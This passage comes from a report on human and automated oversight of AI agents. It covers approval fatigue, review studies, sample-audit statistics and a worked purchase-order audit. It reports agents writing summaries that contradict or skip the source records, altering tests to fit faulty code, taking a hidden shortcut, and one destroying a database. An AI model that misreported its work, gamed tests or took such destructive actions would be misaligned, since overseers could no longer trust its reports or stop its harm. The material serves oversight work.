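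ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA reported nearly 600 cancellations in total, but it is unclear how many resulted from the tool's use. The cancelled contracts may also have had other problems that the reviewers knew about.

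Lavingia admitted the code had flaws and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. This is a reasonable defence if the reviewers had the time and knowledge to disagree with the list. But they started with a wrong contract value and a confidently worded reason to cancel, and the evidence against cancelling might be on a page the model was never given. Reviewers who concentrated on the flagged contracts would also have missed any wasteful ones that weren't flagged.

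### Reports that contradict the records

The VA's tool could not read past the first pages, but agents that can open every file do not always open them all. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models on records created for four public-service tasks, including a city budget and a hospital's staffing plan. The models were run 2,400 times under four instructions, ranging from "Do what you want" to a request for a short summary of the files. None of the tasks involved purchasing, but summarising bids or contracts is similar work.

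When the instruction asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only 50%, so in at least 36% of runs they wrote a summary without opening those records. Some of these summaries may have only listed the file names, which the instruction arguably allowed. With the three open-ended instructions, the agents opened the records in 97% of runs but produced something in only 19%.

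The researchers also compared the claims in the agents' files with the records. Claude Sonnet 4 left a file that contradicted the records at least once in 13.3% of its open-ended runs. In an additional test, the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted the records in 35% of its 60 runs. No other model did, but most wrote little or nothing that could be checked. Sonnet 4.5 worked on the problems hidden in the records in 87% of its runs, far more often than the other models, and finished with correct, checkable files in 47%.

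The mistakes included budget figures and record counts that differed from the source files. The researchers had the records to compare, so they could find these mistakes with fixed rules, without an AI judge or a panel of experts. Someone who received only the finished report would have had to open the same files to notice. A file counted as contradictory if it had even one wrong figure. Most of the models were small or already old, so current agents may do better.

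## What reading everything catches and costs

A person who reads every execution detail before it takes effect can prevent harm. The agent at PocketOS destroyed a database in about nine seconds, so even a careful review the next morning would have come too late.

A full review can also catch a fault that nobody predicted, while a test can catch only problems its author thought of. The fly laboratory had no test for an agent that used one fly to represent the whole group, and people found the shortcut by reading the steps. *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), describes a similar limit in AI reviewers, which examine the code that exists and rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

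Reading also preserves people's understanding of the work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Teammates learn how a system fits together partly by reading each other's changes. If they stop, fewer of them will know how to repair the system.

This is a strong case, but it depends on people noticing the faults in what they read.

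### How many faults people notice

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

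The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have clicked more freely than usual. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case tiredness explains only part of the fall. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. But even if the true detection rate were three times as high, people would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

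People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan's experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, though the rate varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants probably noticed that an action went beyond the task and approved it anyway because it seemed helpful, so 59.6% is not purely a detection rate.

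The participants in that experiment had no other task, read descriptions in plain language, and saw an overreaching action in more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Most real work with agents is closer to the testers' situation.

In the earlier example of 1,000 purchase orders, a reviewer who caught 70% of faulty orders stopped 14 of the 20. At the measured rates of 59.6% and 13.6%, the reviewer would stop about 12 and about three, respectively. Those rates are for shell commands and don't apply directly to purchase orders, but a company that has never tested its reviewers has little reason to assume they catch 70%.

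The difficulty of what people review matters, as well as the amount. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labeling the change as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference. But the developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which is also when mistakes are hardest to find later.

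### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

Careful reviewers could also have an approval rate this high. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of how careful people are, because it shows what they do when they should refuse.

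Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are clearly willing to say no. Plans appear less often than permission requests, and a person can usually understand one without working out what a command does. (Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean finding a fault in it, since the user may simply prefer another approach.)

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A company may therefore believe that its staff approve every action when many of them approve none.

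Practitioners describe their habits somewhat more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think that figure is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

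Most of them (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% look harder at requests they did not expect. This is sensible when dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails when the harm lies in an ordinary-looking value, such as an amount in cents where the tool expects dollars.

Yan's results suggest that sending people fewer requests may not be enough to make them read the remaining ones properly. Participants who first wrote their own rules received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% among participants whose approval was needed for everything. The rules had already settled some requests, so the two groups did not see quite the same ones. Even so, the shorter list did not make people stricter. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, although the experiment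 did not test this.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. That could well be a better use of their time, but they would no longer be reviewing every step.

### How people review agents' code

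Approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code are separate jobs, because an action such as deleting a remote file may leave no trace in the code. Someone who reads every line of the finished change can still miss the deletion.

People often don't read the code either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in AIDev, the public collection that Kraishan also used. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest. People helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

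The comparison with people's work suggests that this isn't neglect of agents' work in particular. The table covers only projects that received pull requests from both agents and people.

| Who wrote the pull request | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Person | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Human reviewers took part about equally often in agents' and people's pull requests. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's. The records don't include anyone who read a change and merged it without leaving a review, so people probably read changes somewhat more often than these figures indicate.

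Reviewers also become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, even though the typical pull request did not get smaller.

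Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reasons to trust agents more would presumably still inspect the code as closely. But people comment mainly when they find something to correct, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not measure whether the code improved, and the agents were updated during the period. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

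Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied an easily overlooked fault in which an agent writes a new function that does the same thing as one the project already has. Someone who later fixes a bug in the original may not know about the copy, so the bug survives there. For each of 617 pull requests to one project, the researchers used a language model to find the new function that most resembled an existing one and scored the resemblance. The scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

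Huang and colleagues then scored the emotions in reviewers' comments across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's work. They conclude that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. That may be right, but tone is weak evidence of what a reviewer noticed. A polite comment can still ask for a duplicate to be removed, and people may see no point in being angry at software. Another limitation is that the duplication result comes from a single project.

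The finding about duplication shows a limit of full review. A reader could study every line of a change and still miss the copy, because the original is in a file the change did not touch. To notice it, the reader must already know the project well.

People intend to be stricter with AI, but they may not follow through. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed code that contained planted faults and had some parts labelled as AI-generated. As Salerno and colleagues summarise the result, the developers looked at the labelled code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

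### How much there is to read

In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it once at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, which is probably longer than it would take to look up the presidents' birthplaces.

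Reading the log may not help much. Passi and Singh note that the records are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that users often still cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint.

Approving short requests takes less time, but the time adds up. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 300 actions would take 40 minutes, and the person would have to be available whenever the agent paused.

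Osmani argues that code review used to keep up because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. Agents have reversed this. Osmani cites Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams adopted AI and found that median review time rose by 441.5% and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells tools to such teams, as Osmani acknowledges, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Osmani concludes that the practice of reading every line is over. That seems right for a team whose agents produce more each day than its members can read, but it is too sweeping for a payment system that changes twice a week.

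### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse the longer people work with agents. A user has to get a task done and also judge whether each step is safe. Most steps are harmless, so the user falls back on quick, habitual judgments. The user also does less of the underlying work and slowly loses the skill to recognise a bad step. Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, arguing that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

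They add that this decline could in turn affect the agents, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on automation has documented lapses of attention for decades, and the falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment fits that pattern. The evidence that AI erodes skill is newer and relies partly on people's own reports and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback into training is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening. Passi co-wrote both *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the agreement between these works is not fully independent.

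One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work proceeds. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. The experienced users who interrupt their agents more often may already be adapting.

If the argument is even partly right, it weakens the claim that full review keeps people able to understand the work. Clicking through a stream of finished steps gives them little practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task themselves without AI, which takes time but seems more likely to preserve the skill.

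### Smaller changes

The best support for keeping changes simple comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Rahman and colleagues' respondents listed limited size among their reasons for trusting an AI-written change. Osmani advises telling agents to make small changes and cites Faros data in which agents' pull requests were 51% larger on average.

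But splitting the work too finely brings back the constant requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish one logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together. This fits the preferences in the *Hedwig* survey, where 11 of the 21 people preferred to check in at important milestones and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. Showing changes afterward works well for edits to a separate copy of the code, which a reviewer can still reject. But payments and deletions need approval before they happen, even if that means interrupting someone.

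### Evidence beside each choice

A reviewer who has to reconstruct why the agent did something will often give up. Osmani recommends refusing to review any change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test results and proof that somebody ran the code. Reviewers should also read changes to the tests with particular care, because an agent can alter a test to match its faulty code.

Good evidence lets a reader check the work without relying on the agent's description of it. In the fly laboratory, one task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A second graph showed the leg's speed with a line at the cutoff between standing and swinging,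 so he could see the labeling rule and the data together.

These graphs take seconds to read, but neither would reveal the one-frame shift that comes from confusing Python's and MATLAB's ways of counting.

Extra evidence is popular, but it is less clear that it improves detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that a list of assumptions did not make people meaningfully more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can even increase misplaced trust. A graph that would make errors in the work visible is probably more useful than a paragraph explaining why the work is correct.

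### A second reader

If two people each have a detection rate of 60% and their misses are independent, together they catch 84% of faults:

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of faults together catch only about 25%. In both cases the true figure is likely to be lower, because a fault that looks routine to one tired reviewer probably looks routine to the next.

Knowing who wrote the work or who has already approved it may also sway the second reader. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) gave each participant four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's job title and AI use. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not. It is therefore better for a second reader to judge the work before seeing the author's rank or the first reader's decision.

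Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second review for consequential actions. That seems a reasonable use of the extra time, although this arithmetic supports it more than experiments on agents' work do.

### Time and authority to refuse

A reviewer who notices a fault must also be able to act on it. Passi and Singh argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what they call a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work, and that managers should remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

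The evidence here is mostly indirect. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely people oversee agents. At Citigroup, the desk covering for absent colleagues escalated none of its alerts. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one, which may reflect a growing backlog. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they do when doubts remain, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

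### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. A run of misses can then trigger a break, retraining or a change of reviewer. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to keep sessions short, though it did not test whether a break restores attention.

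Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the system must block any that a reviewer approves. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the scores. If reviewers expect a low score to count against them, they may start refusing harmless work to be safe.

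## Auditing a sample: how many items, which ones and what to do next

Accountants and factory inspectors worked out most of the method for sample audits long before AI agents existed. It has five steps:

1. Define the item and the fault. The item might be one refund, one purchase order or one pull request. The definition of a fault should be specific enough for two reviewers to agree on it.
2. Choose the sample at random from a complete list.
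3. Examine each item closely, using the original request and outside records as well as the agent's own account.
4. Infer the fault rate, correcting for the faults that reviewers miss.
5. Act on the result, following rules that the organisation wrote down beforehand.

The definition and the rules have to come first because people who have already seen a fault can usually think of a reason not to count it.

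A complete list is harder to get than it sounds. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that nobody can find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If a refund agent ignores some customers, they won't appear in the list of refunds it paid, so the sample has to come from customers' requests. When auditors test whether a company followed its own procedures, PCAOB also says they should ordinarily count any selected item they cannot examine as a failure. The same rule suits agents, because the worst-documented work would otherwise drop out of the sample.

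### How many items

Let p be the fault rate, d the detection rate and n the number of items in the sample. A randomly chosen item is faulty with probability p, and the reviewer notices the fault with probability d, so each item has a probability pd of turning up a fault. The chance that it turns up nothing is 1 − pd. If the items are independent, the chance that all n turn up nothing is (1 − pd)^n, so:

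chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − pd)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd)

| Fault rate | Items needed if reviewers notice every fault | Items needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 59,914 |

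Halving a reviewer's detection rate doubles the number of items they must check. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a planted command. A reviewer who caught faults at that rate would need to check about 2,200 items to detect a 1% fault rate. Someone reading slowly with all the documents should catch a much larger share. The PCAOB accepts that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a fault, but holds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for agents' work, where a fault may be a wrong but plausible number in the right field.

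The total number of items hardly matters unless it is small. If 1% of items are faulty and the reviewer catches every fault, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of 294 items out of 10,000, or 258 out of 1,000. These figures assume that no item is drawn twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* sets out a version of the calculation for imperfect tests, which vets use to screen shipments of animals. A rule such as "check 10%" therefore works poorly. With a 1% fault rate, it gives only about a 65% chance of finding a fault among 1,000 orders, while among 100,000 orders it means reading many times more than necessary.

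### When the sample is clean

Suppose a perfect reviewer reads n items and finds no faults. The highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives:

np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a sample of n items with no faults is consistent with a fault rate of up to 3/n. A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. An example in *AS 2315* also fits the rule. If an auditor can tolerate a rate of 5%, which is 3/60, a clean sample of 60 is usually enough.

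With imperfect reviewers, the rule limits only the share of items in which they would find a fault, which is pd. Dividing by d gives the limit on the fault rate itself:

highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3/(nd)

A clean sample of 300 then means a fault rate of up to 2% if reviewers notice half the faults, and up to about 7% if they notice 13.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of no harm how thorough the search for harm was, which corresponds to d, and how many patients the researchers studied, which corresponds to n.

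*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a company has read 300 orders from one agent and 3,000 from another, and found no faults in either sample. The limits are 1% and 0.1%, but the second is lower only because the company read more orders, so it doesn't show that the second agent is ten times safer. The paper recommends starting with an honest estimate based on everything known beforehand, such as the results of earlier audits, then updating it with the sample.

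A clean sample is very weak evidence that there is no rare disaster among the items. If exactly one of 10,000 orders would ruin the company, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A reviewer who notices 60% of faults would find it 1.8% of the time. The company would have to sample 9,500 orders to have a 95% chance of including it. A hard limit on the size of an order is a much better defence.

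A clean sample also gives no evidence about faults that reviewers cannot see, such as the fly shortcut, or about harm that appears only when all the items are taken together. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the general point, for animal disease, that being certain a population is disease-free would require a perfect test of every member, and no perfect test exists.

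### Which items to read

A simple random sample is as likely to include a $40 order as a $40,000 one, so auditors usually separate them. The PCAOB directs auditors to examine individually any item they can't justify leaving to chance, such as one large enough to cause an intolerable error by itself, and they sample only from the rest.

They can then divide the remaining items into groups of similar items and draw a random sample from each, which is called stratified sampling. A company might group orders by supplier, by value or by whether the agent had bought the item before, and sample new suppliers more heavily because it expects more trouble there. It must then estimate the number of faulty orders in each group separately and add the estimates. Suppose 9,000 orders go to familiar suppliers and 1,000 to new ones, and reviewers read 100 from each group. If they find one fault among the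 familiar suppliers and five among the new, the estimates are 90 and 50 faulty orders, or 140 in total, before any correction for missed faults. Pooling the samples would give a rate of 6 in 200, or 300 faulty orders, which is more than twice as many.

Another method gives every dollar, instead of every order, the same chance of selection. Suppose the orders total $12 million and the company wants 300 selections. It lists the orders with a running total, picks a random dollar from the first 40,000, selects the order containing that dollar, and does the same for every 40,000th dollar after it. An order for $40,000 or more always enters the sample, while a $400 order has a 1% chance. If perfect reviewers find nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, overpayments probably make up no more than 1% of the total, or $120,000.

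Sampling by value works best for finding overpayments. It rarely picks an order that the agent recorded at far too low a value, or a cheap order that causes another kind of harm, such as a $30 bottle of the wrong cleaning chemical. Companies worried about those faults need a separate sample in which every order is equally likely to be picked.

Reviewers should also record the size of each error, because a pass or fail mark hides small ones. In the purchasing example, one of the invented agents paid $412 for each order worth $400. A random sample of 100 of its 4,800 orders would show $1,200 in overpayments. Multiplying that by 48 to cover all the orders gives the full year's loss of $57,600. Real prices vary, so an actual estimate would be rougher. The PCAOB illustrates the same calculation with an auditor who finds $3,000 of errors in one-twentieth of the items and projects a total of $60,000.

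### When new batches keep arriving

An agent that places orders every week produces a series of batches, and the company has to decide whether to accept each one. Manufacturers faced this problem with deliveries of parts and solved it with acceptance sampling. An inspector checks a fixed number of items from each batch and accepts the batch only if the number of faults is at or below a set limit. According to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards institute NIST, the military versions date from the Second World War, and civilian standards bodies later adopted them.

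Suppose a company reads 125 orders from each weekly batch. It accepts the batch if those orders contain at most one fault under normal inspection, or none under tightened inspection. The table shows how often a large batch would pass, assuming reviewers notice every fault in the orders they read.

| Fault rate in the batch | Passes normal inspection | Passes tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | 78% |
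| 1% | 64% | 28% |
| 3% | 11% | 2% |

Tightened inspection catches more bad batches but also rejects more than a fifth of the good ones, so using it all the time would be wasteful. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspectors switch to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to normal after five in a row pass. If five batches fail during one period of tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches based on samples until the supplier has corrected the cause.

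These rules carry over to agents fairly well, since the standard also covers records and administrative procedures. But the standard assumes that each batch is produced under much the same conditions. A new model version breaks that assumption because it can behave quite differently from the old one, as the two versions of Claude Opus in *AgentLens* did. A company should start a new series, without counting past good behaviour, whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. The Department of Defense also warns that its plans don't suit fault rates of a few per million, so they don't help with very rare disasters.

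### Testing every record with software

Auditors increasingly use software to check all of a company's records, for example by matching every invoice with a shipment, which may make sampling seem unnecessary. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) sets rules for such tests for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

The software may flag dozens or hundreds of items. The auditor must find out whether these, separately or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weak controls. The auditor can sometimes group items that share a trait and investigate them together. For instance, many small differences between invoices and payments may all come from changes in the exchange rate. If the auditor tests only certain items, such as the largest, the others still need attention whenever they could reasonably contain a serious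 error.

Some commenters on the draft asked whether an auditor who tests every record and flags none has sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because it depends on the circumstances. It added that an auditor who has matched all invoiced quantities with shipped quantities may still need to read a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders.

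That advice is especially relevant to agents, because an order and a delivery record written by the same agent can match and both be wrong. The new rules also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that reaches them through the company's systems. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) discusses testing whether the company modified that information. Someone auditing an agent should likewise check whether the agent modified any file it could edit.

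### Faults with a common cause

One model that places all the orders may make the same mistake every time the same situation comes up, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications, and used scanners to look for security flaws. They scored how consistently a feature, such as a login page, had the same flaws across programs written by the same model. Average scores ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, but four of the six models scored 100% for account registration. Scanners raise false alarms, though a manual check confirmed roughly three-quarters or more of the findings.

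Different models also share some faults. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found 104 names of non-existent software packages that all five tested models invented. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), a much smaller study of nine scripts, found that nine of 17 types of vulnerability appeared in code from all three models tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Switching suppliers may not remove a fault. None of these studies covered purchasing, but a model that repeats itself in code will probably do so in other tasks.

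If reviewers draw individual orders at random from a finished pile, their chance of including a faulty one depends on how many are faulty, not on whether the faults share a cause. Clustering lowers that chance when reviewers save time by reading orders in blocks. Suppose an agent placed 10,000 orders in 100 runs of 100, and every order in one run is faulty. A random sample of 300 individual orders has about a 95% chance of including a faulty one. Three whole runs chosen at random also contain 300 orders, but the chance that they include the faulty run is 3%.

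Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items read from each block, and ρ is how similar the items in a block are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical results). In the example ρ is 1, so 300 orders give only as much information as three independent ones. Even if ρ were 0.1, they would give only as much as about 28.

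Reviewers' misses can cluster as well, and a larger sample doesn't solve that. Suppose 1% of orders are faulty, all in the same way, and reviewers have a detection rate of 60%. If each miss is a separate lapse of attention, reviewing 1,000 orders gives a 99.8% chance of finding the problem. If instead reviewers always recognise six kinds of fault in ten and never recognise the other four, the chance is about 60%, even if they read every order. A second reviewer with different knowledge would then help more than reviewing another 1,000 orders.

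Clustering also makes it riskier to assume the audit's result will hold for next month's orders, because the agent may face a situation that never arose during the audit and get it wrong every time.

The same clustering makes each discovery more valuable. If a model misreads a supplier's catalogue, the same misreading probably affects other orders from that catalogue, which auditors can find by searching the records, whereas a clerk's mistyped quantity reveals little about other orders. PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of faults as well as their number. In an audit of agents' work, the cause may well be the most useful finding.

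### An audit of 10,000 purchase orders

Suppose a hotel group's AI agent placed 10,000 purchase orders in three months. Each item in the audit is one order together with the staff request behind it, the delivery note and the invoice. An order is faulty if it has the wrong goods, quantity, supplier, address or bank account, or a price more than 5% above a fresh quote. The group will accept a fault rate of up to 1%, but it will investigate more widely if it finds any sign of fraud, whatever the rate. It writes all this down before the audit starts.

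The finance staff compile the list of orders from bank payments and suppliers' statements, because the agent's log could be incomplete. They also pick 100 staff requests at random and confirm that the agent acted on each one. They then read all 50 orders that cost more than $20,000 and find nothing wrong.

They will sample the other 9,950. To measure the detection rate, a manager plants errors in 25 old orders, and the reviewers find 20 of them, or 80%. A clean sample would then need 373 orders to rule out a 1% fault rate with 95% confidence:

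ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 373

The staff draw 400 individual orders at random from the whole three months. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 67 hours. They find two faults:

- A hotel requested 12 boxes of soap, and the agent ordered 12 cases of ten boxes each.
- The agent paid $1,900 into a new bank account after an email announced that a supplier had changed banks. The supplier had sent no such email.

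The estimate for the 9,950 orders is:

share found faulty = 2 ÷ 400 = 0.5%

fault rate = 0.5% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.6%

faulty orders ≈ 62

Two faults are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 faulty orders to about 220, which extends above the group's limit of 1%, or about 100 orders. The group therefore cannot accept the orders yet, even though the best estimate is below the limit.

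The group deals with the bank account first, because it may still be able to recover the money and more could be leaving. The PCAOB notes that fraud usually calls for a broader response than error. The group suspends payments to every account that changed during the three months, which affects 19 orders from six suppliers. Staff phone each supplier on a number from an old contract and discover that a second supplier's new account is also false. Payments for five orders went to the two false accounts. The group reports the fraud to its bank and sets the payment system to block any new account until a person has confirmed it by phone.

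The soap order was wrong because the hotels' request form uses boxes, the supplier's catalogue uses cases, and the agent copied the number without converting it. The staff check all 214 orders to suppliers that sell by the case and find the same error in 37. They return what they can and add a unit to the request form.

The staff found 42 faulty orders among 233 by searching for the two causes. A random sample of 233 would have contained about one of them.

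The staff can't subtract 42 from 62 and conclude that 20 faulty orders are left, because the 62 was so uncertain. Although they have dealt with the causes of the two faults in the sample, they also can't drop those faults and treat the other 398 orders as a clean result, because any sample looks clean once people remove the faults they found in it.

Instead, the staff draw a fresh sample of 400 from the roughly 9,300 orders that nobody has read. If they find no faults, the corrected rule of three gives a limit of 3 ÷ (400 × 0.8), or about 0.94%. The group can then accept the remaining orders under its own rule, though as many as 87 of them could still be faulty. This limit assumes that the staff detect 80% of faults, but finding 20 of 25 planted errors is also consistent with a true rate of 60%, which would raise the limit to 1.25%. A cautious manager would therefore plant more errors or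 read more orders. If the fresh sample turns up a new kind of fault, the staff will have to search for its cause too, and the group will have no grounds for accepting the rest.

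## Checking every action automatically

The hotel group's audit found two false bank accounts only after the agent had paid money into them. An automatic check can run before each action takes effect, so it can prevent harm that an audit would find only afterwards. But it can catch only what its limit, specification or judgement covers. The table shows roughly which of the five kinds of failure each type of check can catch.

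| Kind of failure | Hard limit | Test or proof | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard left out | Only if the system refuses to continue without it | If someone specified the safeguard | Sometimes |
| Different meaning substituted | Only if the result is extreme | If the specification states the meaning | Sometimes |
| Authority exceeded | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Limit missing | Yes, once someone sets one | If it covers extreme values | Sometimes |
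| Harmless items that add up | If the limit covers the total | If it covers the whole sequence | Rarely, if it sees one item at a time |

### Limits on money and access

A payment provider can automatically reject every refund above $200. Because this check depends only on the amount, it blocks these refunds whether the agent confused dollars with cents, believed a fraudster or ran into a software bug. But it also lets through any wrong refund of $200 or less.

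A cap on each item limits how large one mistake can be, but not how many there are:

largest total = cap per item × number of items

Suppose the refund shop in the earlier example had only its $200 cap. An agent that wrongly refunded 500 customers in a day could pay out $100,000, and every refund would pass. The shop's other limit, $5,000 a day, would stop the agent after 25 refunds of $200. But the daily cap has the same weakness over a longer period. If nobody noticed the problem for 30 days, the shop could lose $150,000:

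largest loss = cap per period × periods before someone notices

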